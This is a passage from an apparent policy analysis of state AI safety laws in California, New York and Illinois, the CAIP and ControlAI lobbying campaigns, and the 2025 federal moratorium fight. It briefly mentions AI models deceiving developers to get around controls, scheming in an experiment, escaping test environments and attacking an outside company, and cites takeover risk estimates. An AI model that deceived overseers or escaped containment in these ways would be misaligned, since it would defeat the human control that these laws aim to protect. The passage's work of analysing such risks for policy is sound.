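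Audits stayed in the bill longer. A draft of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 would have required them from 2030, but amendments on 5 September removed the requirement, so the largest companies did not have to give outsiders access to confidential documents. Winshell (2025), in the San Francisco Public Press article *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

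Start-ups and their investors gained most from the revenue threshold. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that a late amendment let frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue disclose only high-level safety details. The bill no longer required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a frontier model. Brakel and Uuk asked for a similar rule in Europe, without success. People who disliked the idea of a new regulator also benefited, because the bill dropped the Board of Frontier Models, which had replaced the division Wiener gave up in 2024.

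SB 53's penalties are much smaller than those in SB 1047. For a model that cost $1 billion in compute to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first serious violation and up to $300 million for a later one. SB 53 allows $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

Although SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 in some ways, it has strengths of its own. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which are often their most capable. If, outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt. If a whistleblower shows that their disclosure contributed to a company's retaliation, the burden of proof shifts to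 the company. Because companies must follow the frameworks they publish, the attorney general can now enforce promises that used to be voluntary.

The law's weak point is that each company writes its own framework, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. It may also revise its promises later if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The law relies on journalists, researchers and competitors to notice a poor framework and embarrass the company.

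### What a company's endorsement is worth

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the amendments, though ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* notes that it would have preferred a federal law. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In a letter to Newsom, it argued that companies that met federal or European standards should count as complying with state rules. SB 53 partly allows this, since the state may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that state bills like this one risked exceeding constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce.

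Trade groups had argued that SB 1047 would damage California's technology industry. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said after the veto that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". That argument is harder to make to a governor about a bill that a leading AI company supports. This is probably the main value of a company's endorsement to advocates.

But an endorsement is also a sign that the bill will not burden the company much. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A company gives up little by supporting a law that requires what it already does, and it gains if the law makes less careful competitors do the same. Advocates who win an endorsement should therefore raise their estimate of the bill's chances and perhaps lower their estimate of how much it will change. Advocates lose more if they have to cut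 a provision to get the endorsement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after the audits had been removed, but nothing shows that its endorsement was conditional on removing them.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored it in the Assembly. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

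Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December to act, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* points out that she used almost all the time available. The technology industry lobbied for changes during those months. In New York, a bill that the governor leaves unsigned at the end of the year can die without a formal veto, so waiting strengthened Hochul's position. As the deadline approached, the bill's sponsors had to accept changes or risk getting no law.

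Hochul first proposed replacing the bill's entire text with that of California's law. Legislators accepted that text as the basis and negotiated some additions, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). On 19 December Hochul signed the original bill, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it early in the new year. New York governors often do this, and the changes are called chapter amendments. In her approval memo, Hochul complained that the original lacked "adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

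The final text uses the same $500 million revenue test as California's law to determine which large developers it covers. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendments also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) judged in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* that the amendments had "dampened considerably" the bill's reach.

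New York's law still goes further than California's in a few ways. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days and disclose who owns them. The state's Department of Financial Services gets a new office with the power to write rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. That power may be the most important addition, because the office can make the law more demanding without going back to the legislature.

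New York's legislature passed its bill before California enacted SB 53, so SB 53 cannot explain that vote, but it does help explain what Hochul was willing to sign. It gave her a text that another large state had enacted and that companies were already preparing to follow, which made her more likely to sign but also weakened the law she signed. Without it, she would have had to accept the bill, veto it or negotiate a compromise from scratch.

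### Does one state's law help the next?

Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of a policy from one government to another. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry (1990) found that a US state was more likely to adopt a lottery if more of its neighbours already had one. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden (2008) studied why policies spread, using antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities. They found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed economically with nearby cities, imitated larger ones and responded to pressure from their states. The effects of imitation faded sooner than those of the other three.

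Illinois was the next state to pass a law on frontier models, and its decision is well described as imitation. Its lawmakers passed SB 315 by a large margin in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that it closely tracked the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. Lawmakers can hardly have been learning from results, because when they voted, California's law had been in force for five months, New York's had not taken effect, and California's first public summary of incidents was not due until 2027. They could see, however, that two governors had signed such laws and that the large AI companies had not left.

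A shared text also gives companies a reason to support matching laws. Once a developer has written a framework for California, complying with a nearly identical law elsewhere takes little extra work, while a different law could mean starting again. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill a "sudden change of heart". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, a post on OpenAI's website, Lehane (2026) described the process as "reverse federalism", in which states agree on safeguards while the federal government works toward a national standard. Matching laws may also be harder for the federal government to override, as MultiState (2025) suggested when New York's bill was still waiting for a signature.

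Illinois copied from the California and New York laws but also required large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Advocates had sought this requirement in both earlier states without success, and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill with it included. Using a common template can therefore make it easier to add a stronger provision, since legislators and companies have only one new idea to argue about. Companies and auditors also had a year and a half to prepare for the audits.

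Three states are too few to measure how much each law raised the odds of the next. All three have Democratic governors, large economies and well-staffed legislatures. Advocates and companies also worked across state lines, so the laws could resemble each other even if no legislator had cared what California did. *Regulating the Frontier*, published by the American Enterprise Institute in late October 2026, compared the same three states. If the laws spread through imitation and its effect fades quickly, states less like California may not follow until they can see some results.

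### Comparing a strong bill with a weak one

Advocates can compare two bills by multiplying each bill's chance of adoption by its benefit if adopted, then adding its effect on later laws:

value of a bill = (chance of adoption × benefit if adopted) + effect on later laws

The effect on later laws is how the bill changes the chances of future legislation, whether the bill itself passes or fails. It is negative if the bill makes a better law less likely.

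The numbers in this example are invented. An advocacy group can back a strong bill with liability, audits and a shutdown requirement, or a disclosure bill that only makes companies publish and report. The strong bill has a 20% chance of adoption and would be worth 100 points. The disclosure bill has a 70% chance and would be worth 40. The expected value is 20 points for the strong bill and 28 for the disclosure bill, so a group that considered only expected value would choose the disclosure bill.

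Suppose the legislature might also pass another strong law a few years later, worth a further 100 points. Campaigning for the strong bill now raises the chance of that later law by 5 percentage points, which adds 5 points, because legislators learn about the problem from the hearings even if the bill fails. The disclosure bill might lower the chance by 15 percentage points, which subtracts 15 points, if legislators conclude from it that they have dealt with AI. It might instead raise the chance by 15 percentage points if it gives the state expertise and evidence.

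| Invented example | Chance × benefit | Effect on later laws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bill | 20% × 100 = 20 | +5 | 25 |
| Disclosure bill that relieves pressure | 70% × 40 = 28 | −15 | 13 |
| Disclosure bill that builds expertise | 70% × 40 = 28 | +15 | 43 |

The disclosure bill is the better choice if the group ignores later laws, but not if the bill lowers the chance of a later strong law by more than 3 percentage points. Nobody can estimate such an effect that precisely, so the group's choice depends mostly on whether it expects a weak law to reduce the pressure for a stronger one or to lead to one.

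The strong bill's effect is also debatable. Leicht argued that SB 1047 left behind an organised opposition that would be more effective next time. If a failed strong bill subtracts 10 points instead of adding 5, its total falls to 10, and even the disclosure bill that relieves pressure is the better choice. But SB 1047 also led directly to the expert report on which Wiener based SB 53. SB 53 passed a year later with less resistance, so Leicht's prediction looks too pessimistic for California, although the industry later put far more money into politics.

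An advocate who expects extremely dangerous models within two years should also give little weight to laws that might pass in five. In the example, this again favours the disclosure bill, unless requiring only disclosure would do almost nothing about the danger, in which case the bill's benefit is much lower than 40.

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the lobbying group Center for AI Policy, has proposed a simpler formula, in which the expected value of the whole AI safety movement is the quality of its policy ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. Excellent ideas therefore achieve nothing if nobody promotes them to politicians. Quality roughly corresponds to a bill's benefit if adopted, and power roughly corresponds to its chance of adoption. Green-Lowe used the formula to argue for spending more on advocacy and less on research, and it works well for that purpose.

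The product of the two factors is less useful for choosing between bills, because the factors are not independent. A stronger bill attracts stronger opponents, so the same advocacy achieves less. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and mostly the same sponsors, and much of the difference in outcome came from what the bills required. The product also leaves out later laws, which can determine which bill is the better choice.

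### Whether a weak law prevents a stronger one

Critics of narrow laws worry that legislators who have passed one will consider the problem solved. Companies can point to it when someone proposes more, and advocates may relax. There was some sign of this in early 2026, after California and New York passed their laws. According to MultiState, which tracks state legislation, advocates looked ready to spend the year putting California's law into practice instead of fighting for new ones. A weak law in one state can also replace a stronger bill in another, as happened in New York.

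Defenders reply that a weak law puts in place what a stronger one will need. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of incidents and of risks from internal models, so the state will have evidence it lacked in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute's report calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. SB 53's findings mention that the state may later need legislation to cover smaller companies.

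In an earlier study, published in 2006, Shipan and Volden tested whether local smoking restrictions made a statewide law seem less necessary or helped lead to one. Local laws were more likely to lead to state laws where health advocates were strong and the legislature was more professional, with better-paid members, longer sessions and more staff. California, New York and Illinois all have highly professional legislatures. By analogy, a weak AI law should be less likely to make a stronger one seem unnecessary there than in a state whose legislators meet for two months a year, provided that advocates keep working after it passes.

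So far, events since 2025 fit the snowball better. Illinois lawmakers added audits to the template about eight months after Newsom signed SB 53. In September, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned of a separate Californian regime. Neither law restores SB 1047's duty to hire an auditor, but they would make such a duty easier to introduce.

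On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations that go beyond the bill he had vetoed. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. It should also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 had only required companies to be able to shut models down. The recommendations would also let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

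SB 53 deserves only part of the credit for this. The governor's announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Those incidents might have led to the same proposals even if California had passed nothing in 2025. They are a less likely explanation for the Illinois audits, which lawmakers approved in May, before that year's most serious incidents became public. SB 53 may also have helped practically, because the Office of Emergency Services, which advised on the recommendations, had been collecting incident reports under the law.

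The evidence suggests that a narrow law can lead to stronger ones, at least in states like California and New York and while advocates keep pushing. The evidence is weaker for the provisions that mattered most to SB 1047's opponents. No state has enacted the bill's duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe or its shutdown requirement, and the November proposals are not yet law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign them.

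## Briefing legislators on extinction risk: the Center for AI Policy and ControlAI

Scott Wiener and Alex Bores already took AI risk seriously when they wrote their bills, but most legislators knew little about it. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in Washington and ControlAI in London tried to change this by telling lawmakers and their staff plainly, in meetings, that advanced AI could cause catastrophes, including human extinction. CAIP closed in 2025 after running out of money. ControlAI has expanded to other countries, and more than 125 British lawmakers have supported its campaign.

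Campaigns like these often report meetings, signatures and speeches, which come early and are easy to count. A meeting shows only that someone agreed to listen, and a signature shows that they were willing to take a public position, but neither changes what an AI company has to do.

### The Center for AI Policy in Washington

CAIP lobbied Congress for about two years. Its model bill would have created a licensing system for advanced AI, with evaluations by independent auditors, and added rules on hardware security, legal liability and emergency powers. Green-Lowe, its executive director, mainly wanted the bill ready for a crisis and did not expect Congress to pass it soon, so CAIP also published a list of smaller proposals each year. The 2025 list covered whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and planning for frontier models.

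Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. To get some of that time, CAIP held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. It also held eight briefings, which reached over 150 staffers, and a demonstration day where researchers showed some of AI's dangers to staff and Representative Bill Foster.

A former staff member admitted after the closure that nobody really knew how much this had achieved. Three congressional offices had accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills, one of which gave a safety office more power. CAIP had endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in press releases. Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom CAIP had endorsed, later questioned AI companies about their security commitments in language that resembled CAIP's candidate survey. The edits are the most substantial result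 because they could become law. But the former staff member did not name the three bills and listed no enacted law among CAIP's achievements.

In the same account, the former staff member blames the closure partly on CAIP itself. It hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and never settled on a clear direction, and two founding members left early. The former staff member also blames funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy and for favouring research, which produces visible results sooner. CAIP had received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the other large funders did not support it.

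CAIP's former staff understood funders to have two main worries about advocacy. The first was that a weak group might use up the little time that congressional offices will give to AI safety. The second was that a clumsy campaign might make the issue partisan or lead to a bad law that Congress never repeals, whereas a failed research project usually wastes only money. People familiar with the funders' thinking told one former staff member that CAIP's failings had mattered more than any general objection to advocacy, and he or she came to give those failings more weight.

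The first worry may be exaggerated, since Foster went to other AI safety events after CAIP's demonstration day. The second is harder to dismiss, and CAIP tried to address it by working with both parties. US tax law also limited funding, because donations to groups that mainly lobby are not tax-deductible and many foundations cannot make them.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began approaching members in December 2024. García Martínez, who did much of this work herself, described its first months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She began with parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she contacted others without an introduction and kept following up until they answered. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 lawmakers. Just over a third were MPs, and the rest sat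 in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

A briefing lasted about 45 minutes. García Martínez started with a one-sentence 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She showed its list of signatories and pointed out the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She reasoned that if she simply asserted the risk, she would have to prove it, and a policy adviser at a campaign group lacked the authority to do that.

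She then explained how developers train AI systems and why they understand so little of what goes on inside them. She might describe an experiment in which models schemed against their developers, or compare AI to bridges and medicines, whose makers must show they are safe before anyone uses them. She also brought press cuttings and a YouGov poll in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release. She asked each parliamentarian to sign ControlAI's statement and, when she remembered, to suggest a colleague she could approach next.

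She estimated that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. Others suspected that chief executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. She answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

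The statement on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page is milder than the briefing. It attributes the warning about extinction to scientists and chief executives, so signatories do not have to predict extinction themselves. They do agree that superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, "would compromise national and global security". They also ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Signing commits a lawmaker to less than supporting CAIP's model bill did, because the statement does not specify what the regulation would require.

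About one in three of the lawmakers who met García Martínez signed. A year later, lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counted 125 signatories after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. lgonza put the success rate at nearly one in two, but this excludes existing supporters, so it does not show that the briefings had become more persuasive. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are also probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation.

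lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and they disclosed this conflict of interest. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it among the fastest, with only about three staff working on Parliament. The ranking depends on whom one counts. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year in all, roughly twice as many as Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. If only MPs count, both gained about 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. ControlAI did have a harder task, because Parliament already knew the other campaigns' issues well.

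Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, another of the eight, did lead to a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008. The campaign got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs and brought more than 100 organisations into a coalition, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent about 10,000 emails by May 2026, which produced perhaps five to ten signatures. The group's staff had collected most of the signatures themselves, so an MP who ignored the statement had little reason to fear complaints from voters.

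ControlAI's totals for other countries need the same careful reading. Its founder, Andrea, reported in *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (2026) that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. ControlAI's US page counts members of Congress and staff together. lgonza separated them and found that only 18 were members of Congress. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and Parliament held several hearings on superintelligence.

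### What changed in Britain

In December 2025 the number of supporters passed 100, but Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported that the government still considered existing rules sufficient. Supporters then began using their positions in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and others proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI advised on the text. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. In September, the government refused to support Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

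The government's own position shifted that autumn. On 13 October, Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that ministers planned to change legislation and improve the response to AI security incidents. Around the same time, they added their own clause to the cyber security bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. But Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that ministers still disagreed about how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

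These powers did not yet exist in November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to examine models and to stop dangerous ones.

| Type of result | CAIP in Washington | ControlAI in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | More than 400 with congressional staff | More than 160 by May 2026 |
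| Signatures | None reported | 125 by May 2026 |
| Speeches and events | Eight briefings and a demonstration day | Two debates in the House of Lords |
| Proposed laws | A model bill and edits to three draft bills | A draft bill, and advice on the shutdown amendment |
| Adopted laws | None reported | None that closed the gaps MPs listed in November 2026 |

The government's clause is the closest thing ControlAI has to a policy result. It amends the same bill as Sobel's amendment seven months earlier and deals with the same companies. But there are other explanations. In July, OpenAI revealed that an AI agent had escaped from a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Britain also had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) notes that his AI minister attends cabinet. ControlAI's briefings may have made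 more MPs receptive when the incident happened, but only the government's internal papers or interviews with officials could show whether the campaign influenced the clause.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, argued in mid-2026 that the field needs much more work like ControlAI's because companies and governments have not adopted even the safety measures that experts already understand. The United States, for instance, still does not require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Segerie thinks competition will keep AI companies from adopting enough safeguards voluntarily, so governments must require them. He expects governments to do so only once perhaps 100 to 1,000 influential people accept that the danger is real. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he had met at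 international forums had never had a serious conversation about it.

Segerie cited estimates by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how much political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is and at 7% under a strong international agreement, though he later raised the second figure to about 19%. These are one researcher's judgements of how much an agreement would reduce the risk, and they do not show how much closer another hundred briefings would bring an agreement.

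Segerie does not expect much from a single meeting. He cited research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation changed people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He therefore wants several independent groups to take the same message to the same officials, and funders to stop treating this as duplication. The small effect is also a reason for some caution about ControlAI's signatures, since a lawmaker who signs after 45 minutes may not defend the position when party leaders oppose it.

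He also rejected waiting for an accident to persuade politicians. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from general release because of its strong hacking abilities, the officials he met took cyberattacks more seriously but showed little interest in loss of control. Birkland's research on focusing events is consistent with his view, since such events have more effect when organised groups are ready to use them.

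Segerie supported his case for shifting resources with two counts. The first was Green-Lowe's 2025 estimate that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time staff working on research and 55.75 on advocacy, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Segerie would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. Green-Lowe was seeking money for an advocacy group at the time. The line between research and advocacy is also unclear, because CAIP's own staff wrote reports to hand out at briefings. The former CAIP staff member thought five to one was more realistic. Even an exact ratio would not show whether the next dollar would do more good in advocacy than in research.

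The second count uses a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group. From it, Segerie found that 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A member can be counted for discussing AGI without considering it dangerous. Segerie could think of only about three members who had introduced a bill.

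He added that the number had grown from a handful in early 2023 and was doubling about every 5.5 months. That rate cannot have held for the whole period, because even one member in early 2023 would have become more than 100 by mid-2026. Growth from five members to 40 requires a doubling only about every 13 months. The faster rate may describe recent growth, and Segerie acknowledged that the trend was not very solid.

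His search of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI had a similar weakness. He looked for exact phrases and concluded that fewer than 1% raised existential risk. He added a correction after a reader found that about 7% raised loss of control in some form. His broader claim that few participants in these debates discuss the most extreme risks still seems right.

Discussions of AI in Congress can also cover very different worries. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April subcommittee discussion that "took a turn toward the existential". One member worried about federal workers entering sensitive data into chatbots, another about AI-generated pornography, and a third about models that might refuse to help with lethal military action. Stricter safeguards might make the last problem worse.

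Anton Leicht doubts that more expert briefings would help. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he argued in early 2025 that briefings had worked in 2023 because politicians knew they did not understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. Advocates could shape their first impressions, and Leicht thinks repeated meetings with Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, led to Britain's AI Safety Summit and its institute for testing models. By 2025, he argued, politicians thought they understood AI. They could also look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, so they no longer regarded advocates as neutral. Leicht concluded that advocates needed political leverage, such as voters who cared about the issue or a party that would adopt it.

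García Martínez found the opposite in Westminster during the same months. Most of the parliamentarians she met knew little about AI and welcomed the chance to ask basic questions. The two accounts are compatible because Leicht was mostly describing leaders and she was mostly describing ordinary members. This is a problem for ControlAI because the lawmakers who are easiest to inform usually have the least power. British ministers control most of what becomes law, and lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Briefing more backbenchers will probably bring more signatures, but it is unlikely to produce a law without pressure from voters or access to ministers.

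### Extinction, present harms and national security

Critics of groups like CAIP and ControlAI worry that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Overall, respondents were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

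The experiments are good evidence that the two concerns don't compete in people's minds, at least right after they read a headline. They are weaker evidence about legislatures, where a committee that spends a month on extinction has one less month for discrimination. The results also suggest that warning about extinction is not the easiest way to win public support. Segerie drew a similar lesson from a 2025 report by the research group Seismic, which suggested people may come to worry about AI through things they already care about, such as jobs or mental health.

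In another experiment, published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislators about AI policy and measured whether the legislators followed up. Stories engaged them about as well as expert information did. This supports García Martínez's advice to give parliamentarians a few memorable points they can repeat to colleagues and voters. But following up on an email is an even earlier step than a signature.

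Hoes and Gilardi did not test headlines about national security, a frame that many advocates adopted after governments lost interest in "safety". The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) also used it, warning in a comment to a federal advisory committee that AI smarter than people "would pose serious national security risks". Leicht accepts that a new frame can help, but only if the policies change with it. In his example, an expert who used to campaign for AI safety returns to Congress as a specialist in AI security and asks for the same limits on open-source models. Leicht expects legislators to recognise the expert and ask what has changed.

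### Candour and the government's own goals

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggests a way to use such frames honestly. Advocates can look for measures that reduce AI's risks and also serve a goal the government already has, provided they really do both. Preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, for example, protects hospitals and power stations now and helps officials notice more extreme threats later. She warns against pursuing safety policies "under false pretenses". She also wants advocates to keep arguing that the risks matter and to prepare stronger proposals for when governments are more interested.

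Segerie thinks advocates already hide too much. He described a joint submission that about ten organisations made to an international consultation. Most of them had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, but they named no specific risk in the submission, not even cyberattacks, because they feared that officials would dismiss the whole document. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own. Segerie argues that, in practice, officials who adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it cannot defend it when it becomes inconvenient.

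Candour also has drawbacks. Segerie acknowledged that international institutions are less willing to invite groups they regard as advocates, and he would not always open a first meeting with the full argument. A lawmaker who finds talk of extinction absurd may also ignore the group's advice on cybersecurity. But ControlAI's experience suggests that advocates sometimes overestimate this risk. People had told García Martínez that lawmakers would never sign such a strongly worded statement, but about a third of those she met signed it.

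ControlAI combined the two approaches. Its staff talked openly about extinction, but used the statement to ask lawmakers to treat superintelligence as a threat to national security and to hold the government to an existing promise. Sobel's amendment was attached to a cyber security bill, which ministers also chose for their own clause. This suggests that advocates can be open about why they want a measure while choosing one that also meets a need the government recognises. Being open also means they won't have to retract anything if they are asked about extinction later.

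The combination can also attract supporters who want different things. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean recognising superintelligence as a security threat, putting guardrails in place, and investing seriously in Britain's own AI. Some people who worry about a race to build superintelligence would want that investment to come with strict limits.

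### Who pays for the expertise

Private donors fund much of the research and advocacy on extreme AI risks, and critics object that this gives a small community too much access to government. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field's growth largely to one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which had granted $330 million by 2023. They describe an elite-led movement with roots in a few intellectual circles and cite the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". The movement also has close ties to the companies it wants to regulate. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave OpenAI $30 million, partly to gain a say in its approach to safety.

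The criticism became prominent in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would steer officials towards distant risks and towards licensing rules that large AI companies could afford more easily than their competitors. CAIP's model bill would have introduced licensing, although Open Philanthropy did not fund CAIP.

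Advocates reply that companies have far more access than they do. According to lgonza, industry outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one in meetings on AI at Britain's science and technology department. MPs told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that they were glad to hear from someone about the risks. Without donors, lawmakers would get even more of their information from companies with products to sell.

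This is a good argument for hearing donor-funded experts, but it does not entitle them to speak for the public. Disclosure helps because a lawmaker who knows who paid for a briefing can look for a second opinion. It helps less if the second expert depends on the same foundation. Segerie's plan to have several groups repeat one message would also work badly if those groups all depended on one foundation.

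CAIP's closure shows another weakness of relying on donors. A handful of funders could decide whether Congress kept hearing from a group that wanted strict licensing, whatever voters thought of it. A trade union can keep campaigning when foundations disagree with it, because its members pay for its work and elect its leaders. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain, but subscribers have no vote on what the organisation asks for.

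## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws: allies from outside AI safety

In the summer of 2025, unions, churches, child-safety groups and conservative broadcasters joined AI safety advocates against a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Unlike ControlAI, many of these outside organisations had members or listeners who would call their own senators. The plan was a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, but it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan from the bill it was part of.

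AI safety advocates had a lot to lose from a ban. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June, and Scott Wiener was still working on SB 53. The ban could have made both bills unenforceable or very expensive for their states.

### A ban inside a budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed the moratorium in 2024. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised it at a hearing in May 2025. Supporters argued that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China, and that a pause would give Congress time to write national rules.

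The House Energy and Commerce Committee put the ban into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. Few Republicans wanted to vote against the president's main bill. The Senate could also pass the bill with a simple majority through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster.

Hiding a major change in a large bill also meant that some members missed it. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, so one member switching from yes to no would have defeated it. Twelve days later, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted that she had not known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no.

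The Senate's Byrd Rule requires everything in a reconciliation bill to be mainly about the budget, and a ban on state laws is not. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted his version on 22 June, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

The change gave senators a second reason to object. Cruz's bill contained $500 million in new money, but opponents warned that states could lose their share of the entire $42 billion broadband programme. A senator from a rural state with no opinion about AI could now object out of concern for internet access. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes the link to broadband as a move that backfired.

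### Who opposed it, and why

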